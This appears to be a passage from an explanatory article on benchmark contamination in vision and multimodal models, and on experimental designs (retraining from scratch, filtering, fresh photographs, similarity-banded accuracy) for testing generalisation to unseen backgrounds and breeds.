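An equivalent experiment for backgrounds would remove a setting from the training images and retrain the model. The tester could remove every beach image or only those with cows, and the two removals may have different effects. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that CLIP needs varied kinds of image in training, both to classify new kinds of image and to recognize a familiar class in a kind of image where that class has not appeared before. In some cases, the model was less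 accurate when it had trained on other classes in the kind of image being tested than when it had trained on no images of that kind. With beaches, this might happen because a model trained on dogs and gulls at the seaside learns to associate beaches with those animals, and so becomes less likely to answer "cow".

In their 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found some indirect evidence about backgrounds. CLIP classified Waterbirds images more accurately when LAION contained similar images. The researchers did not retrain CLIP without the similar images, so the higher accuracy may have another cause, such as typical, clearly visible birds having more close matches on the web and also being easier to recognise.

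The same study notes that a CLIP model scored only 7.45% on iWildCam without further training. Training on a huge web collection evidently does not guarantee accuracy on wildlife camera images. The unfamiliar viewpoint may contribute to the low score, as may the animals' names, which CLIP has to match to the images as text.

It is harder to remove a breed from the training images than to remove drawings, because a classifier can often recognise a drawing from its texture, while a filter for papillons has to tell one small dog from another. Captions are unreliable, since many owners write "our new puppy" without naming the breed, and a search for "papillon" also returns butterflies because the word is French for butterfly. A strict visual filter would have to discard every picture of a dog that might be a papillon, including many of other breeds. The model would then do worse on papillons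 partly because it had seen fewer dogs, so the tester would need a comparison model trained after removing the same number of other dog pictures at random.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Contamination can also come from smaller collections, such as ImageNet. Many researchers start from a network already trained on ImageNet and train it further for their own task. This invalidates BREEDS as a test of unseen breeds, because a network trained on all of ImageNet has already learned to tell the papillon and the Great Pyrenees from hundreds of other classes, using more than a thousand labelled pictures of each. Training it to call bloodhounds and Pekineses "dog" may still show whether that label carries over to papillons.

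ImageNet training can also affect tests on new places and styles. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this in several of DomainBed's datasets by comparing two ways of adapting networks trained on ImageNet. Retraining only the last layer keeps the ImageNet features, while retraining the whole network makes more use of the new training images. If the network learns how to handle the test from the new images, retraining the whole network should work better.

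The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy in percent. Office-Home contains 65 kinds of object in four styles. MoCo-v2 is a self-supervised method, meaning it trains on images without their labels.

| Earlier training | Test images | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with labels | PACS photographs | 97.7 | 97.4 |
| ImageNet with labels | PACS sketches | 45.9 | 77.1 |
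| ImageNet with labels | Office-Home, average | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| MoCo-v2, without labels | Office-Home, average | 43.4 | 57.3 |

Retraining only the last layer worked as well as retraining the whole network, or better, when the test images were photographs like ImageNet's, but much worse on sketches. In most cases, the more a test set resembled ImageNet, the better retraining only the last layer did by comparison. Yu and colleagues conclude that information about the test images leaks in through the pretrained weights. A training method can then rise in the rankings by preserving ImageNet features, without learning any better from the training images. They recommend training from scratch or starting from a self-supervised network. When they reran ten methods under their revised rules, the ranking changed.

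The evidence for dependence on ImageNet features is good, but the recommended remedy is less certain. Retraining only the last layer lost its advantage with self-supervised networks, which the researchers take as a sign of less leakage. But a single new layer may instead be unable to make good use of self-supervised features. With SimCLR, another self-supervised method, retraining only the last layer reached 11.8% on Office-Home, against 34.2% for retraining the whole network. Pretraining on ImageNet without labels also still exposes the network to the pictures. For a claim about unseen breeds, it is safer to remove those breeds from the training images and repeat the pretraining, as Beery and colleagues did with ImageNet's animals.

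Yu and colleagues also measured how much choosing settings on the test images raises accuracy. On three NICO++ contexts (grass, outdoor and water), average accuracy rose by 1.26 points when they chose settings separately for each context, and by 0.72 points when they made a single choice for all three. Testing each trained model in several new contexts therefore reduces this leak of test information, but it doesn't address any leak from the images used in pretraining.

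### Models that answer questions about pictures

A multimodal language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. Because it is trained on text as well as images, it can learn from text alone that surfboards belong on beaches. As a result, besides missing objects in unusual places, it may report an object that the scene suggests but the picture doesn't contain.

A test that offers a short list of labels, as ImageNet-D did with MiniGPT-4, will hardly reveal invented objects.

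A better test asks the same yes-or-no question about pictures with and without the object, in both kinds of scene. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is there a surfboard in this picture?" at these rates (the figures are invented):

| | Beach | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Surfboard present | 96% | 84% |
| Surfboard absent | 22% | 2% |

The kitchen makes the model miss 12 more surfboards per 100 pictures that contain one, and the beach makes it report 20 more per 100 pictures that contain none. With equal numbers of all four kinds of picture, the model is right 87% of the time on beaches and 91% of the time in kitchens. The kitchen, though the unusual setting, therefore looks easier by overall accuracy but harder in a test that uses only pictures with surfboards, so the tester needs the figures for all four kinds of picture. A general tendency to answer "yes" would raise every cell in the table,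 but it would not by itself explain why the answers change with the scene.

Two further tests help to locate the cause. If the tester shows the surfboard alone on plain grey and the model still misses it, the kitchen background is not the cause. The tester can also replace the picture with the words "a photograph of a beach" and ask the model whether a surfboard is likely to be in it. If the objects it rates as likely from the words are the same ones it wrongly reports in the pictures, its errors probably come at least partly from associating those objects with the scene. People should first check the pictures that are supposed to have no surfboard, because there may be one in the distance.

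A model trained on web-scale image collections may have been trained on a public photograph together with a description of it, or on the benchmark's own questions and answers. The simplest protection against this contamination is to use new questions about new pictures.

### Designs that still work

Contamination usually raises a score, so a failure is easier to interpret than a success. CLIP loses accuracy in CounterAnimal's uncommon settings and on the more distant scenes of ImageNet-OOC1k, which is evidence of a weakness whether or not its training data included such scenes. A high score in an unusual setting is ambiguous, because the model may have generalised or may have seen many similar pictures. The designs below differ mainly in how much of this ambiguity they remove.

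**Training from scratch** gives the tester the most control. On a set the size of Living-17, a university laboratory can leave out whole breeds and repeat the experiment with several splits. Web-scale data requires much more computing time and storage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used about 18 terabytes of storage and about 8,000 hours of graphics-processor time to train 28 small CLIP models, or nearly 290 hours per model. The results also apply only to the models the tester trained, which may be much weaker than the one people use. They can show that a training method works on new backgrounds, but not that a particular commercial model does.

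A tester can choose the images for such an experiment by filtering. A similarity filter needs no new labels and removes few images, so the retrained model stays close to the original. But it leaves most of the context in place, as it left most of the drawings. To remove a whole setting, the tester has to label a sample, train a classifier on it and keep only the images that are clearly free of that setting. The labelling is practical, since 19,000 images take about 19 to 25 hours at the 750 to 1,000 an hour that the annotator managed in the rendition study. The loss of data is a bigger drawback, since that study kept fewer than a third of its images as photographs. The tester therefore also needs a control model trained on a random sample of the same size. Both kinds of filter require access to the training images, which many companies do not give.

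A tester can use new photographs even with closed models. If the tester takes the pictures after the developer stopped collecting data, the model cannot have trained on them. The tester must keep the pictures private, because later versions of the model may train on anything the tester publishes or sends to the developer. A recent upload date doesn't prove that a photograph is new, because people post old photographs too. The main weakness of this method is that a new photograph can show a very familiar scene, such as a papillon on a lawn.

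New photographs are most useful alongside a public test, with usual and unusual settings in both. Suppose a model scores 90% in usual settings and 82% in unusual ones on the public test, but 88% and 70% on the new photographs. The gap has grown from 8 points to 18. The model may have trained on the public photographs taken in unusual settings, or the new ones may be harder. To check, the tester can run an older model whose training data predate both sets. If its gap also grows by about 10 points, the new photographs are probably just harder.

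If the training images are public, the tester can **report accuracy by similarity** without retraining anything. The tester finds the nearest training image for each test image, sorts the test images into bands of similarity, and reports the accuracy and number of images in each band. This requires computing features for the whole collection and searching it. A model that does well even in the lowest band has probably not relied on close matches. Accuracy that rises with similarity is harder to interpret, because images with many close matches tend to be typical and easy. The tester can check for this by plotting the same bands for a network trained on different data. If that network's accuracy rises just as steeply with similarity to the first model's training images, the difficulty of the images explains the rise better than contamination does. A single measure of similarity also mixes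 the object with its surroundings, so for a background test it is better to search separately with the object alone and the background alone.

When testers cannot establish whether the test backgrounds or breeds are new to the model, they should **state that novelty is unknown**. The results can still show, for example, that the model recognises 85% of cows photographed on beaches, which is often what a user needs to know, but not that it recognises cows on backgrounds it has never seen. Comparisons between models are also open to doubt, because the model with the higher score may only have trained on more pictures of beaches.
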